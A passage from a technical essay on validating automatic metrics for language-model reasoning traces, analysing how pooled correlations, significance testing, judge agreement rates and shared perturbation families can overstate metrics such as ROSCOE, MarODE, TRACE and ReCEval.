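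If researchers keep each expert's labels, they can check an evaluator separately on the reasoning traces the experts agreed on and the ones they contested. For example, the three experts for CodeRQ-Bench agreed on 133 of the 139 traces about summarising code before they discussed any of them. If an evaluator gets many of those 133 wrong, noisy labels are unlikely to be the reason. Researchers should still report results on the contested traces, since a metric that does well only on the clear ones may be of little help where people most want it.

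### Mixing easy and hard material

Pooling traces from different datasets can create a correlation that exists in none of them, or hide one that exists in all of them. Suppose that 90 of 100 traces for grade-school problems are sound, and 50 of 100 traces for olympiad problems are. Metric A scores traces at random within each set but always gives the grade-school traces higher scores, perhaps because their sentences are simpler. Metric B scores every sound trace above every unsound one within each set, but it also scores every olympiad trace above every grade-school trace.

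| | D, grade school | D, olympiad | D, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric A | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| Metric B | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.07 |

Of the 8,400 pooled pairs that contain one sound and one unsound trace, 5,000 compare traces from different sets. In 4,500 of these, the sound trace is the grade-school one, so metric A ranks them correctly just by scoring the easier set higher, and metric B ranks them incorrectly.

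ROSCOE's scores shift between datasets in this way, so Golovneva and colleagues were right to compute D separately for each dataset. Nandi and colleagues pool their perturbed traces across two collections of claims or across five models, but they assigned the levels of damage at random. A trace's source therefore has no systematic relation to its label, so pooling is unlikely to create a correlation, though it can weaken one.

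Expert ratings and answer accuracy have no such protection, because harder problems produce worse work. For example, *TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) proposes a metric based on the structure of arguments. A small language model labels each sentence of a trace by its role, such as claim, evidence or self-monitoring. A fixed formula then rewards clear roles and good sequences, such as evidence followed by a claim, and penalises hesitation. Kim and Yang ran seven models on 39 benchmarks. Across the 273 combinations, the correlation between average TRACE score and answer accuracy was 0.74.

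Much of that correlation probably reflects the difficulty of the benchmarks. On harder questions, models' outputs contain more hesitation and more wrong answers, so the score and the accuracy fall together. Comparing the seven models within each group of benchmarks holds the questions fixed. Calculated this way from the published averages, the correlations for the seven groups are −0.16, −0.05, 0.29, 0.32, 0.53, 0.71 and 0.92. Each rests on only seven points and is very uncertain, but their median of 0.32 is far below 0.74. When Kim and Yang instead held the model fixed and compared benchmarks, the correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.91.

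They also found that correct answers scored 0.04 to 0.07 higher on average than incorrect ones in all six subject areas. This is better evidence, though each area still combines several benchmarks that may differ in difficulty. Comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question would remove differences in question difficulty.

A single outlier can also distort a correlation. The lowest of the seven correlations, −0.16, comes from ARC, a set of school science questions on which six of the models scored between 95% and 98% and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 81%. Without Kimi, the correlation is 0.51. An outlier can just as easily push a correlation up. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn showed in 2020 that a few unusually bad systems could make a machine translation metric look much more reliable than it was. Any metric could separate those systems from the rest, but its scores for the remaining systems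 could agree far less with people's ratings.

A single correlation can mislead when it covers material that varies widely in difficulty or in the strength of the models. A scatter plot with a different colour for each dataset usually makes the problem obvious. Researchers should report the correlation within each dataset alongside the pooled one, and repeat the calculation without the most extreme points.

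### Significant but tiny

A result is statistically significant if it would be unlikely when there is no real association. With enough data, even a negligible association is significant. The MarODE perturbation test has 25,800 traces for each model. If the seven levels of damage are equally common and the scores have no ties, the standard error of D for random scores is about 0.77 / √n, or 0.0048. A D of 0.01 is then significant at the usual 5% level, although the scores order only 50.5% of pairs correctly.

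ROSCOE's contradiction scores had a D of 0.0146 on traces by GPT-OSS-20B. That is about three standard errors from zero, so the association is probably real, but it corresponds to agreement on only 50.7% of pairs. Each of the MarODE datasets has 150 expert-rated traces, and with that few, D has to reach about 0.12 to be significant. A metric could fall short of that threshold and still have a D many times larger than one that was significant on the larger sample.

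Nandi and colleagues face the same difficulty when they ask whether more worked examples in the prompt improve the traces. They report no consistent or statistically significant differences between prompts with one, two and four examples, but their table marks 38 of the 45 comparisons as significant, including all three for MarODE.

Both statements could appear in the same work because the median differences are so small. None reaches 0.005, and MarODE's are all below 0.002. They also show no steady trend, since MarODE's scores fell slightly from one example to two, then rose slightly from two to four. The differences are detectable but almost certainly unimportant, so the practical conclusion holds even though the wording is wrong.

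For the LLM judge, two comparisons are significant even though the median change is zero. Nandi and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which depends on whether the increases outweigh the decreases, so a result can be significant when most scores stay the same and the few that change mostly go in one direction.

To show that a difference is too small to matter, researchers should decide in advance what size would matter and confirm that the whole confidence interval falls below it. For a reasoning metric, one sensible yardstick is how far the score drops after a single damaging edit.

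Percentages can also exaggerate the difference between two small correlations. Nandi and colleagues report that MarODE's correlation with damage is 235% to 279% higher than ROSCOE's. The largest figure comes from claims in the LIAR dataset with one example in the prompt, where MarODE's D is 0.262 and ROSCOE's is 0.069. This means that MarODE orders 63% of pairs correctly and ROSCOE 53%. The comparison also uses an average of ROSCOE's scores, some of which hardly respond to this damage. ROSCOE's semantic-similarity scores alone have a D of 0.117, and MarODE's is 124% higher. MarODE is still clearly ahead on this test.

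### Agreement within one point

Some published figures sound like strong agreement but would be fairly high by chance alone. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model reasons in the traces it is most confident about. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, scores each trace from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality. To validate the judge, the researchers had ten people label 500 samples without seeing its scores. The judge was within one point of the human score 78% of the time.

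On a five-point scale, two raters will often score within one point of each other by chance. If they choose independently, with all five scores equally likely, there are 25 equally likely combinations. Five are identical and eight differ by one point, so the raters are within one point of each other 13 / 25 = 52% of the time. If both use only the scores 3, 4 and 5, again with equal likelihood, chance agreement rises to 7 / 9, or 78%. This is a realistic concern because most people avoid the bottom of a scale when most of the material is decent.

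Pathak and colleagues also report a Spearman correlation of 0.73 between the judge's scores and the human scores, which would not occur if the two were independent. The 78% would establish very little on its own, but the correlation is much better evidence that the judge's scores reflect something people recognise.

The tolerance is also large compared with the differences the researchers want to measure. They convert the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100, on which one point becomes 25. Two of their models have nearly the same answer accuracy but differ by 18.8 on this scale. The judge can still detect such a gap because averaging over many traces removes its random errors, but averaging does not remove a consistent preference for one model's style. A judge could favour one model by nearly a full point on every trace and still count as agreeing with people.

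A table showing how often each human score occurs with each judge score would reveal such patterns. For a shorter summary, researchers can report exact agreement, weighted kappa (which penalises larger differences more heavily), and the average difference between judge and human scores for each model.

### Several names for one quality

The judge's four scores may also measure fewer than four distinct qualities. Its scores for faithfulness, coherence and utility correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.98, whereas its factuality scores correlated with the other three at only 0.35 to 0.61. Pathak and colleagues describe the first three as a single axis of logical quality. Their overall score is a plain average of all four, so that axis has three quarters of the weight.

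A judge's scores for different qualities may correlate because the qualities are actually related. A model that loses track of an argument may do badly on all of them. But a judge can also form one general impression and base several scores on it. Overlapping definitions in the judge's instructions make this more likely. For example, utility includes correct calculation, which Lee and Hockenmaier count under validity.

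Pathak and colleagues found that leaving out any one of the three related scores hardly changed the results. This is weak evidence that the overall score is well constructed, because the results would also hardly change if the three scores were nearly copies of one another.

Perturbations can distinguish between the two explanations. Adding "43 is a prime number" to the egg solution should lower utility and leave factuality unchanged. Changing three trays to four throughout should lower factuality and leave coherence unchanged. If all the scores fall together after each edit, the judge is rating one overall quality rather than several separate ones, and the researchers should report a single score.

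### Checking against answer accuracy

A high correlation shows only that a metric tracks the quality it was compared with. Kim and Yang compared TRACE with answer accuracy, which is easy to obtain in large amounts but differs from sound reasoning. The egg solution with 3 × 12 = 38 reaches the correct final answer, so a metric that rightly penalised its reasoning would correlate less well with accuracy.

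Kim and Yang describe two ways in which a TRACE score can disagree with whether the answer is correct. TRACE can give a high score to fluent reasoning from a false premise, which is a real failure for a measure of validity. It can also give a low score to a correct answer that a model reached by a lucky guess. They count this as a false negative, but a low score may be right for a measure of reasoning quality. Both cases count as mistakes in their correlation.

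Three researchers labelled the roles of 400 sentences, but only to test the classifier inside TRACE, so their labels provide little evidence about whether the final score reflects good reasoning. For open-ended questions, TRACE's preferences between two models matched those of GPT-4.1, another automatic judge, on 64% of mathematics questions, 56% of coding questions and 50% of creative writing tasks. Random choices would match 50% of the time.

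The FRS judge has a related weakness, because its prompt includes the correct answer. It could give higher scores to traces that end correctly, and human raters who knew or worked out the answer might do the same. Part of the correlation of 0.73 would then come from both rewarding correct answers. The reasoning score can't depend on accuracy alone, though, since two models that each solved 63.6% of the same set of mathematics problems differed by 16.5 points in reasoning score.

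The remedy for both metrics is to compute their correlation with expert ratings separately for traces with correct answers and traces with incorrect ones. A metric that only predicts whether the answer is correct would have little correlation with the ratings in either group.

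## When a metric and its test share perturbation families

A metric can also do well on planted errors because its makers built it around the same kinds of damage. Operators that do similar damage in a similar way form a perturbation family. For example, repeating a step and repeating a definition belong to one family, while replacing a number and replacing an arithmetic sign belong to another. If a metric and its test share a family, a high Somers' D is good evidence that the metric detects that family, but much weaker evidence that it detects the errors models make on their own.

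### How operators get into a metric

Researchers can build the operators into a metric in four ways, and they may use several at once.

The simplest way for a metric and its test to share a perturbation family is for someone to design the score for a particular perturbation operator. For example, someone who plans to test on repeated steps can write a formula that detects repeated steps. It is honest and sensible to test a score on the error it was designed to detect, but passing that test is no evidence that the score detects other errors.

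Researchers can also train a model on perturbed traces as examples of bad reasoning. The model then learns whatever distinguishes them from intact traces. This includes clues that only an editing program leaves, such as a later step that still uses the original value of a number the program changed.

Even without such training, they may use perturbed traces to choose between versions of a metric, such as different checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) or different weights for the parts of a score. If they keep the version that best separates perturbed from intact traces, they have fitted the metric to the perturbation operators.

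Finally, the metric can make perturbations itself. Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *FACT-E*, score a trace as follows:

1. Cut the trace after one of its steps.
2. Have a language model write a damaged continuation from that point, with a chosen kind of error such as an omitted step or a wrong operation.
3. Ask an LLM judge whether it prefers the original continuation or the damaged one.
4. Repeat this for every cut and every kind of error. The faithfulness score is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the original.

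A trace with five steps has four places to cut, so three kinds of error at each give 12 comparisons. If the judge prefers the original in nine of them, the score is 0.75. FACT-E multiplies this by a second score, which estimates how confident a model is that the trace leads to the correct answer. A language model wrote both continuations in much the same style, so comparing them is meant to cancel a judge's bias towards its own writing.

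The faithfulness score depends on which errors are on the list. If the original continuation already contains a wrong operation, the judge has little basis for preferring it to another with a wrong operation, and the score falls towards one half. If the original instead rests on a misreading of the question, the judge may still prefer it to a continuation with an obvious wrong sum, and the score stays high. A test with planted errors from the same list would therefore overstate how well the metric detects errors. Sun and colleagues also used the scores to select solutions and to choose examples for prompts, and those experiments avoid the problem because they do not depend on planted errors.

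The usual precaution in machine learning is to test a model on items it did not see in training. This removes none of the four problems if the training and test items were made with the same operators. Suppose a program subtracts a point for every sentence that appears twice. On a thousand new problems, half of them with a repeated step, its D would be 1.00 if the intact solutions contained no repetition. If the repeated steps were replaced with wrong sums, its D would be 0. New problems prevent a model from succeeding by memorising particular solutions, but a duplicated sentence looks the same in every problem. Researchers have to keep a whole family of operators out of a metric's development to find out whether it detects other kinds of perturbation.

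### ROSCOE's scores and the errors they suit

ROSCOE has 11 scores that need only the problem and the trace. They fall into four groups: semantic alignment (SA), semantic similarity (SS), logical inference (LI) and language coherence (LC). In the table, *h* is the trace with steps *h*ᵢ, and *s* is the problem with sentences *s*ⱼ. A sentence's alignment is its highest cosine similarity with any sentence in the other text, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

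| Score | Group | Calculation | Planted error it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness-Step | SA | Average alignment of the steps with *s* | Hallucination |
| Faithfulness-Token | SA | The same, averaged over single tokens (words or parts of words) as well as steps | Hallucination |
| Info-Step | SA | Mean of Faithfulness-Step and the average alignment of the problem's sentences with *h* | Hallucination, missing step |
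| Repetition-Token | SA | 1 − the highest average token alignment between a step and an earlier one | Repeated step |
| Info-Chain | SS | (1 + cos(*h*, *s*))/2, with one vector for each whole text | None in particular |
| Repetition-Step | SS | (1 − the highest cosine between two steps)/2 | Repeated step |
| Self-Consistency | LI | 1 − the highest probability that two steps contradict each other | Negated step |
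| Source-Consistency | LI | 1 − the highest probability that a step contradicts a sentence of *s* | Negated step, changed fact |
| Perplexity-Chain and Perplexity-Step | LC | 1 / perplexity, which is high when a language model gives the words a low probability | Grammar error |
| Grammar | LC | Average probability that a step is grammatical | Grammar error |

The scores match the errors by design. Golovneva and colleagues write that they used their taxonomy of errors both to create the metrics and to evaluate them. Repetition-Step is the clearest case. If step 3 of the egg solution appears twice, the two copies have a cosine of 1 and the score is exactly 0, the lowest possible value. The score can go wrong only when an intact trace also contains two nearly identical steps. This does not happen in EQASC, where D for repeated steps is 1.00, but it happens occasionally in EntailmentBank, where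 D is about 0.91.

Seven further scores compare the trace with a reference solution. Planted errors are almost useless for testing these scores because the intact trace is the reference, so any measure of overlap gives it a perfect score and gives most altered versions a lower one. Even ROUGE, which just counts shared words and phrases, reached a D of 1.00 on all six perturbed datasets. Against the experts' ratings of overall quality, its ROUGE-L version had a D of 0.59 for GSM8K and 0.23 for e-SNLI.

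### What training added to ROSCOE

Golovneva and colleagues also trained on perturbed traces. They continued training SimCSE, an existing embedding model, on seven datasets, including all six that they later used for the perturbation tests. Each training example consisted of a problem, its intact solution and a perturbed solution. Training moved the problem's vector closer to that of the intact solution and further from that of the perturbed one. They drew 500,000 samples from each dataset. EntailmentBank has only 1,840 problems, so each one came up more than 270 times on average.

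They chose the checkpoint in the same way. Every 100 training steps, they computed

Σ [cos(s, r) − cos(s, h)] / 2B

on a separate set of problems, where *B* is the number of examples in a batch, and they kept the model with the highest value. The test used a third set of problems, but the same 12 rules produced the perturbations in all three sets.

With the trained model, the best SA score on each dataset had a D between 0.76 and 1.00 for planted errors and between 0.34 and 0.58 for errors that experts found. The metric seems to do better on planted errors because its model was trained on the same kinds of perturbations. But Golovneva and colleagues also ran ROSCOE with two off-the-shelf embedding models, the original SimCSE and all-mpnet, and at first sight those results contradict this explanation. The table gives the highest D among the SA scores.

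| Dataset | Labels | Trained SimCSE | Original SimCSE | all-mpnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | Planted errors | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| MATH | Planted errors | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| AQUA | Planted errors | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| ProofWriter | Planted errors | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| EQASC | Planted errors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ASDIV | Planted errors | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| DROP | Experts | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
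| GSM8K | Experts | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| e-SNLI | Experts | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| CosmosQA | Experts | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| SemEval | Experts | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Training made a large difference only on ASDIV. Solutions in ASDIV are single equations, so they have no repeated steps and only the arithmetic rules apply. Golovneva and colleagues suggest that training taught the model how problems relate to equations. Source-Consistency, whose entailment model had no such training, reached 0.77 on ASDIV, so a model can detect many of these edits without having been trained on them.

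However, the comparison is less informative than it looks. On the four perturbed datasets where the two SimCSE columns match, the highest value comes from Repetition-Token. Its published correlations before and after training are identical to three decimals for all 44 combinations of dataset and perturbation. Training is very unlikely to have left them all unchanged, so the token vectors probably came from the original model both times. The same is true of the four expert-rated datasets where the columns match. On these, all-mpnet's lead is a difference between two off-the-shelf models, so it isn't evidence that training did harm.

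Info-Chain is a much better score for judging the effect of training because it uses the same cosine that training changed, the one between the whole problem and the whole trace.

| Label | Trained SimCSE | Original SimCSE | all-mpnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated step, EntailmentBank | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Shuffled steps, EntailmentBank | 0.94 | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| Negated step, EntailmentBank | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
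| Overall quality, DROP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Overall quality, GSM8K | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Overall quality, e-SNLI | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Overall quality, CosmosQA | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Overall quality, SemEval | −0.04 | −0.12 | 0.08 |

Info-Chain's highest D, averaged over the six perturbed datasets, rose from 0.27 to 0.83 with training. Golovneva and colleagues cite this as evidence that training improves the metric. But its average D for the experts' ratings of overall quality fell from 0.08 to 0.05, and none of the five values after training is statistically significant. Training made the model much better at detecting errors produced by the 12 rules, but apparently didn't help it predict which reasoning experts consider good.

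The expert-rated traces also came from other datasets and writers, so the different material could explain part of the gap. To separate the two explanations, researchers need the same material with different edits.

### The same dataset with new edits

Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *RECEVAL*. They kept the EntailmentBank dataset and ROSCOE's error categories but altered the intermediate conclusions of each solution to make the errors more realistic and harder to detect. The table compares ROSCOE's published results on its own perturbations with its results on the new edits. The SS scores use the trained embeddings, and the LI scores use an entailment model without that training.

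| Planted error | SS, ROSCOE's rules | SS, new edits | LI, ROSCOE's rules | LI, new edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Negation | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Swap | 0.67 | 0.09 | −0.05 | 0.16 |

The negation row is the most informative. The entailment model detected the new negations almost as well as the old ones, so the new ones can't have been much harder in general, yet D for the trained embeddings fell by more than half. Most likely, training had fitted the embeddings to the way ROSCOE's rules negate a step.

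Another possible reason is that many steps in EntailmentBank repeat facts from the problem, so negating one makes it contradict the problem's text. Intermediate conclusions don't appear in the problem, so comparing the trace with the problem gives less evidence that one has been negated. For repeated steps, where the design of the scores matters more than the training, D fell only from 0.91 to 0.81.

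ReCEval, the metric that Prasad and colleagues propose, splits each step into premises and a conclusion and calculates four values:

- the probability that the premises entail the conclusion, according to an entailment model
- log g(conclusion | premises) − log g′(conclusion), which measures how much more probable the conclusion becomes once a language model has the premises
- 1 minus the highest probability that the conclusion contradicts the problem or an earlier conclusion
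- log g(answer | steps so far) − log g′(answer | earlier steps), the information that the step adds about the model's answer.

Here *g* and *g′* are probabilities from trained language models. If a step raises the probability of the answer from 0.2 to 0.8, it adds log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A repeated step should add almost nothing. For each measure, the trace's score is the score of its worst step.

On the new edits, ReCEval had a D of 0.89 for hallucinations, compared with 0.62 for the best ROSCOE score. Against the experts' ratings of overall quality, its D was 0.36 on GSM8K and 0.22 on DROP. This drop doesn't cleanly measure how much ReCEval depends on the perturbations, because overall quality covers every kind of error, while the 0.89 covers only hallucinations. The experts' hallucination labels would be a closer match, but both datasets have too few of them to be of much use.

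ReCEval's lead over ROSCOE is also much smaller on expert ratings. Prasad and colleagues report ROSCOE's best values as 0.28 and 0.19, but leave out its language coherence scores. One of these, Grammar, uses a classifier that checks only whether each sentence is grammatical. Its D for overall quality on the same DROP traces is 0.22, as high as that of a metric for correctness and information.

### ROSCOE under MarODE's operators

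Nandi and colleagues argue that ROSCOE depends on its own perturbations. None of its four groups of scores had a D above 0.14 with MarODE's 14 operators, after values close to 1 in the original tests. They conclude that ROSCOE is strongly coupled to the mechanical edits it was designed to detect. But the operators were only one of many changes:

- The test used model-written traces with graded labels instead of reference solutions with yes-or-no labels.
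- ROSCOE ran with all-MiniLM, a small off-the-shelf embedding model, and with a different entailment model.
- Each result covered all 14 operators together, whereas Golovneva and colleagues had reported the highest value for any one kind of error.

Nandi and colleagues changed ROSCOE's embeddings, so the version they ran never had ROSCOE's training. Their experiment therefore can't test whether that training had fitted ROSCOE to its own perturbation rules.

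The last change alone could account for most of the drop. With all-mpnet embeddings, Repetition-Token has a D of 0.91 for repeated steps in EntailmentBank, but it averages only 0.11 over all eight kinds of perturbation. The averages for ROSCOE's six embedding-based scores range from 0.09 to 0.18. A test that mixed the eight kinds in equal numbers and compared them with the same intact traces would give these averages. Without its specially trained embeddings, ROSCOE would therefore have dropped to about the same level under its own perturbation rules. Info-Chain averages 0.72 with the trained embeddings, so it would be the score to test on new perturbation operators.

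In the same experiment, MarODE ordered about 63% of pairs correctly, compared with 53% or 54% for ROSCOE. The claimed gain of 235% to 279% is unstable because it is relative to ROSCOE's correlations, which are very close to zero. When calculated separately for each of the five models that wrote the traces, the gain ranges from about 200% to 324%.

### MarODE under its own operators

Nandi and colleagues designed both MarODE and the 14 operators, so the same question applies to their metric. MarODE averages three components, called coherence, quality and evidence alignment.

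The coherence score is based on 256 random walks through the steps of a trace. Each jump goes to a different step, and the probability of jumping from step *i* to step *j* is proportional to exp(cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)/τ), where eᵢ and eⱼ are the steps' vectors and τ is a constant temperature. The score is the share of jumps that land on a neighbouring step. Jumps to the previous step count as much as jumps to the next one, so reversing the whole trace would hardly change the score.

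This score also depends on the number of steps. Suppose that all jumps are equally likely. In a trace with *n* steps, each jump then has *n* − 1 possible destinations. The *n* − 2 steps in the middle each have two neighbours, and the first and last steps have one each. Over a long walk, the program visits every step equally often, so the expected score is

[(n − 2) · 2 + 2 · 1] / [n(n − 1)] = 2(n − 1) / [n(n − 1)] = 2/n

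A trace with five steps scores 0.40 and one with six scores 0.33. An added step lowers the score even if it's a useful one. (MarODE starts its walks in the first third of the trace, which changes these values slightly.)

Real jumps are not equally likely, and how unequal they are depends on the temperature, which Nandi and colleagues do not give. If two destinations have cosines of 0.8 and 0.2, the first is 1.8 times as likely as the second at a temperature of 1 and about 400 times as likely at 0.1. At low temperatures, a duplicated step could even raise the score if the copy directly follows the original, because the walk keeps jumping between the two and each jump counts as coherent.

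Five of the 14 operators insert material that could form a new step: duplication, irrelevant elaboration, definitional redundancy, unsupported conclusion and final verdict insertion. However, under the formal definition, every operator preserves the number of steps, which is hard to reconcile with duplication, since it repeats steps word for word. Running the public code and counting the steps before and after each operator would show whether any of them adds a step.

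A rough calculation suggests that the effect could be large. Suppose those five operators always add one step each, and the number of steps in unedited traces has a standard deviation of 1.5. A program that only counted steps and preferred shorter traces would then have a D of about 0.3, slightly better than MarODE's 0.24 to 0.29. With a standard deviation of 3 steps, its D would be about 0.17. Step count is therefore an obvious baseline for any test of this kind. It is unlikely to explain all of MarODE's D, since the evidence component, which averages over the steps, reaches 0.20 to 0.24 alone.

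The quality component is the mean of two scores, and one of them, redundancy, clearly mirrors a perturbation operator. It compares the sets of words in every pair of steps. If *d* words appear in only one of the two steps, the pair's penalty is exp(−d/4), and the score is 1 minus the average penalty. An exact copy has *d* = 0, so its penalty is 1. In a trace of *n* steps with little overlap, copying one step therefore lowers the redundancy score by 2/(n(n + 1)). If all jumps are equally likely, coherence falls by the same amount, because 2/n − 2/(n + 1) = 2/(n(n + 1)). Coherence has a weight of 1/3 in the total and redundancy only 1/6, so the change in step count would lower MarODE's score twice as much as the repetition itself.

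The other half of the quality component can work against the redundancy score. It tracks a value *p* that starts at 0.5 and follows the equation

dp/dt = k(S − 0.5) · p(1 − p)

where *k* is a constant, S = (e − c + 1)/2, and *e* and *c* are the probabilities that a step is entailed or contradicted by the previous one. MarODE solves this numerically, but it has a simple exact solution. If each step lasts one unit of time, the log-odds of the final *p* are k/2 times the sum of *e* − *c* over the steps. A sentence entails itself, so a copy placed directly after the original has *e* close to 1 and raises *p*. With *k* = 1, one copy would raise it from 0.50 to about 0.62. In a four-step trace, the redundancy score would fall by 0.10, so the quality component as a whole could go up slightly after a duplication.

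For evidence alignment, MarODE finds the evidence sentence most similar to each step. If the similarity is high enough, the step gets 0.5 plus a multiple of the entailment probability, minus a multiple of the contradiction probability. The evidence alignment score is the average over all steps.

Nandi and colleagues have two good arguments that they did not simply fit MarODE to its test. They weighted the three components equally, although leaving out evidence alignment would have raised D for three of the five models. MarODE's agreement with expert ratings was also positive and statistically significant on all four datasets, which the choice of operators cannot explain. The table compares the components' D on both standards.

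| Score | Perturbations, range over five models | Experts, EntailmentBank | Experts, ProofWriter | Experts, GSM8K | Experts, StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.17 to 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Quality | 0.01 to 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Evidence alignment | 0.20 to 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.14 | Not given | 0.07 |
| MarODE | 0.24 to 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
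| ROSCOE, average of scores | 0.06 to 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.09 |

On GSM8K, coherence alone agrees with the experts almost as well as the full metric does. If the experts preferred shorter solutions, the number of steps could explain some of that agreement, and the same step-counting baseline would show it.

The quality component hardly responds to the perturbations, yet on ProofWriter and StrategyQA its scores agree with the expert ratings better than those of either of the other two components. If Nandi and colleagues had chosen the weights by performance on their own perturbations, they would probably have given it little or no weight and lost one of the more useful parts of the metric.

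## Testing on errors the metric has not met

Researchers can test a metric on unfamiliar errors by withholding whole perturbation families from its development or by using natural errors.

### Withholding a family

A test with held-out families runs as follows:

1. Group the operators into families. Edits by one language model may all share its style, so a different model or a person should write the withheld ones.
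2. Withhold one family from all of the metric's development, including the choice of cutoffs.
3. Develop the metric with the remaining families and test it on the withheld one.
4. Repeat this for every family.
5. Have people who have not seen the metric make a final test set. They need the definition of the criterion, but not the formula or the list of operators.
6. Report the result for each family separately, with the number of traces and a confidence interval.

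The outsiders matter most when people design a score by hand, because a designer who knows the withheld error family can still write a formula for it. Outsiders also test the finished metric, whereas steps 2 to 4 test versions that each lack one family. If the makers correct a weakness that the outsiders' test set reveals, they need a new set to test the corrected version.

Here is an invented example with five families. The middle column gives Somers' D when the metric's makers used all five families during development, and the last column gives D for each family when they withheld that family.

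| Family | D, family used in development | D, family withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated material | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Off-topic material | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Changed numbers | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Negated claims | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Missing steps | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.70 |

An average of 0.70 corresponds to ordering 85% of pairs correctly, but the metric orders only 53% correctly when the error is a missing step. The average also weights every error family equally, although natural errors are not spread so evenly. If missing steps made up 40% of the errors in real traces and the other families 15% each, the weighted average would be 0.54.

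Real evaluators can fail even more badly on one kind of error. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) tests verifiers, which check whether an AI agent has done its task, on runs with planted faults and on clean control runs. The score is positive if a verifier flags faulty runs more often than clean ones. When the agent's claims did not match the state of the system, one verifier scored 0.90, and two others scored −0.27 and −0.94. The last flagged clean runs far more often than faulty ones. An average over all the faults could easily hide this failure.

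### Baselines that expose shortcuts

A metric can do well on a withheld family of errors for a trivial reason, such as when the perturbation makes traces longer and the metric gives shorter traces higher scores. Researchers can check for this by running much simpler scorers on the same test, the easiest being word count and step count. If either orders the traces about as well as the metric does, the test is weak evidence that the metric analyses the reasoning.

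In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) report enough detail for a rough check on length. They trained a "planner", a model that writes reasoning for a second model to turn into a final answer. Part of the planner's reward came from an evaluator that scored the reasoning. To train this evaluator on mathematics, they had a language model add one of seven kinds of flaw to reference solutions from GSM8K. The references average 50 words. The table gives the average length of the flawed traces and how often the evaluator scored the reference above the flawed version on problems held out of training.

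| Flaw | Average words | Reference scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | 50 | 97.8% |
| Dropped case | 56 | 98.5% |
| Premature answer | 44 | 99.6% |
| Unit mismatch | 57 | 99.6% |
| Unsupported jump | 49 | 99.3% |
| Wrong operation | 50 | 99.7% |
| Wordy but empty reasoning | 235 | 99.3% |

Length alone probably doesn't explain the evaluator's accuracy. Flawed traces average 79 words, but the wordy ones account for nearly all of the difference in length from unflawed traces. A rule that always prefers the shorter trace would probably get nearly all of the 292 wordy pairs right. If it got half of the other 1,595 right, its accuracy would be about 58%, compared with 99% for the evaluator. Length is also almost no help with arithmetic slips, and the evaluator still ordered 97.8% of those pairs correctly.

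The evaluator passes the check on length, but it may have learned to recognise the editing instead of the flaws, because a language model had edited every flawed trace and none of the references. Instructing the model to keep most of the original wording and to update later calculations reduces this risk, since simpler edits leave behind old numbers that reveal the change. Still, the test used the same seven flaws and the same kind of editing as the training data, and Han and colleagues do not claim that the evaluator generalises much beyond them. They could test this by training on six flaws and testing on the seventh, and by having the language model reword the references without adding errors.

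A classifier that sees the trace without the problem can detect shortcuts of this kind. Researchers train it on some of the problems to tell perturbed traces from intact ones, and test it on the rest. A high score does not always indicate a shortcut, because some errors, such as 3 × 12 = 38 in the egg problem, are visible in the trace alone. But if an edit changes three trays to four throughout the solution and recalculates the later sums to match, the error is visible only by comparison with the problem. A classifier that still identifies the edited version must be using a side effect of the editing or a pattern in the problem set, such as totals that are rarely so high.

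McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, ran a similar check at OpenAI. They paid contractors to insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT, and trained classifiers to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. Small models did poorly, so the edits left no obvious mark. Larger models did steadily better, but accuracy alone cannot show whether they detected the bugs themselves or subtler marks of editing.

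### A strong judge as the baseline to beat

The remaining baseline is a strong, current LLM judge with a sensible prompt. It tests whether a specialised metric is worth having at all. He, Zhang and Roth (2023), in *SocREval*, made an early comparison of this kind. They had GPT-4 rate the overall quality of traces from 1 to 5 on four of the datasets with expert ratings from ROSCOE. They also tried three changes to the prompt, which they named after techniques of the Socratic method:

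- *Definition* tells the judge to consider both the explanation and the answer.
- *Maieutics* has the judge write an analysis of the trace before giving a score.
- *Dialectic* has the judge answer the question itself before it scores the trace.

The table gives Somers' D with the experts' ratings of overall quality. SocREval combines all three changes.

| Evaluator | GSM8K | e-SNLI | DROP | CosmosQA | Average |
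|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSCOE, best score without a reference | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, Dialectic only | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4, Maieutics only | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| SocREval | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

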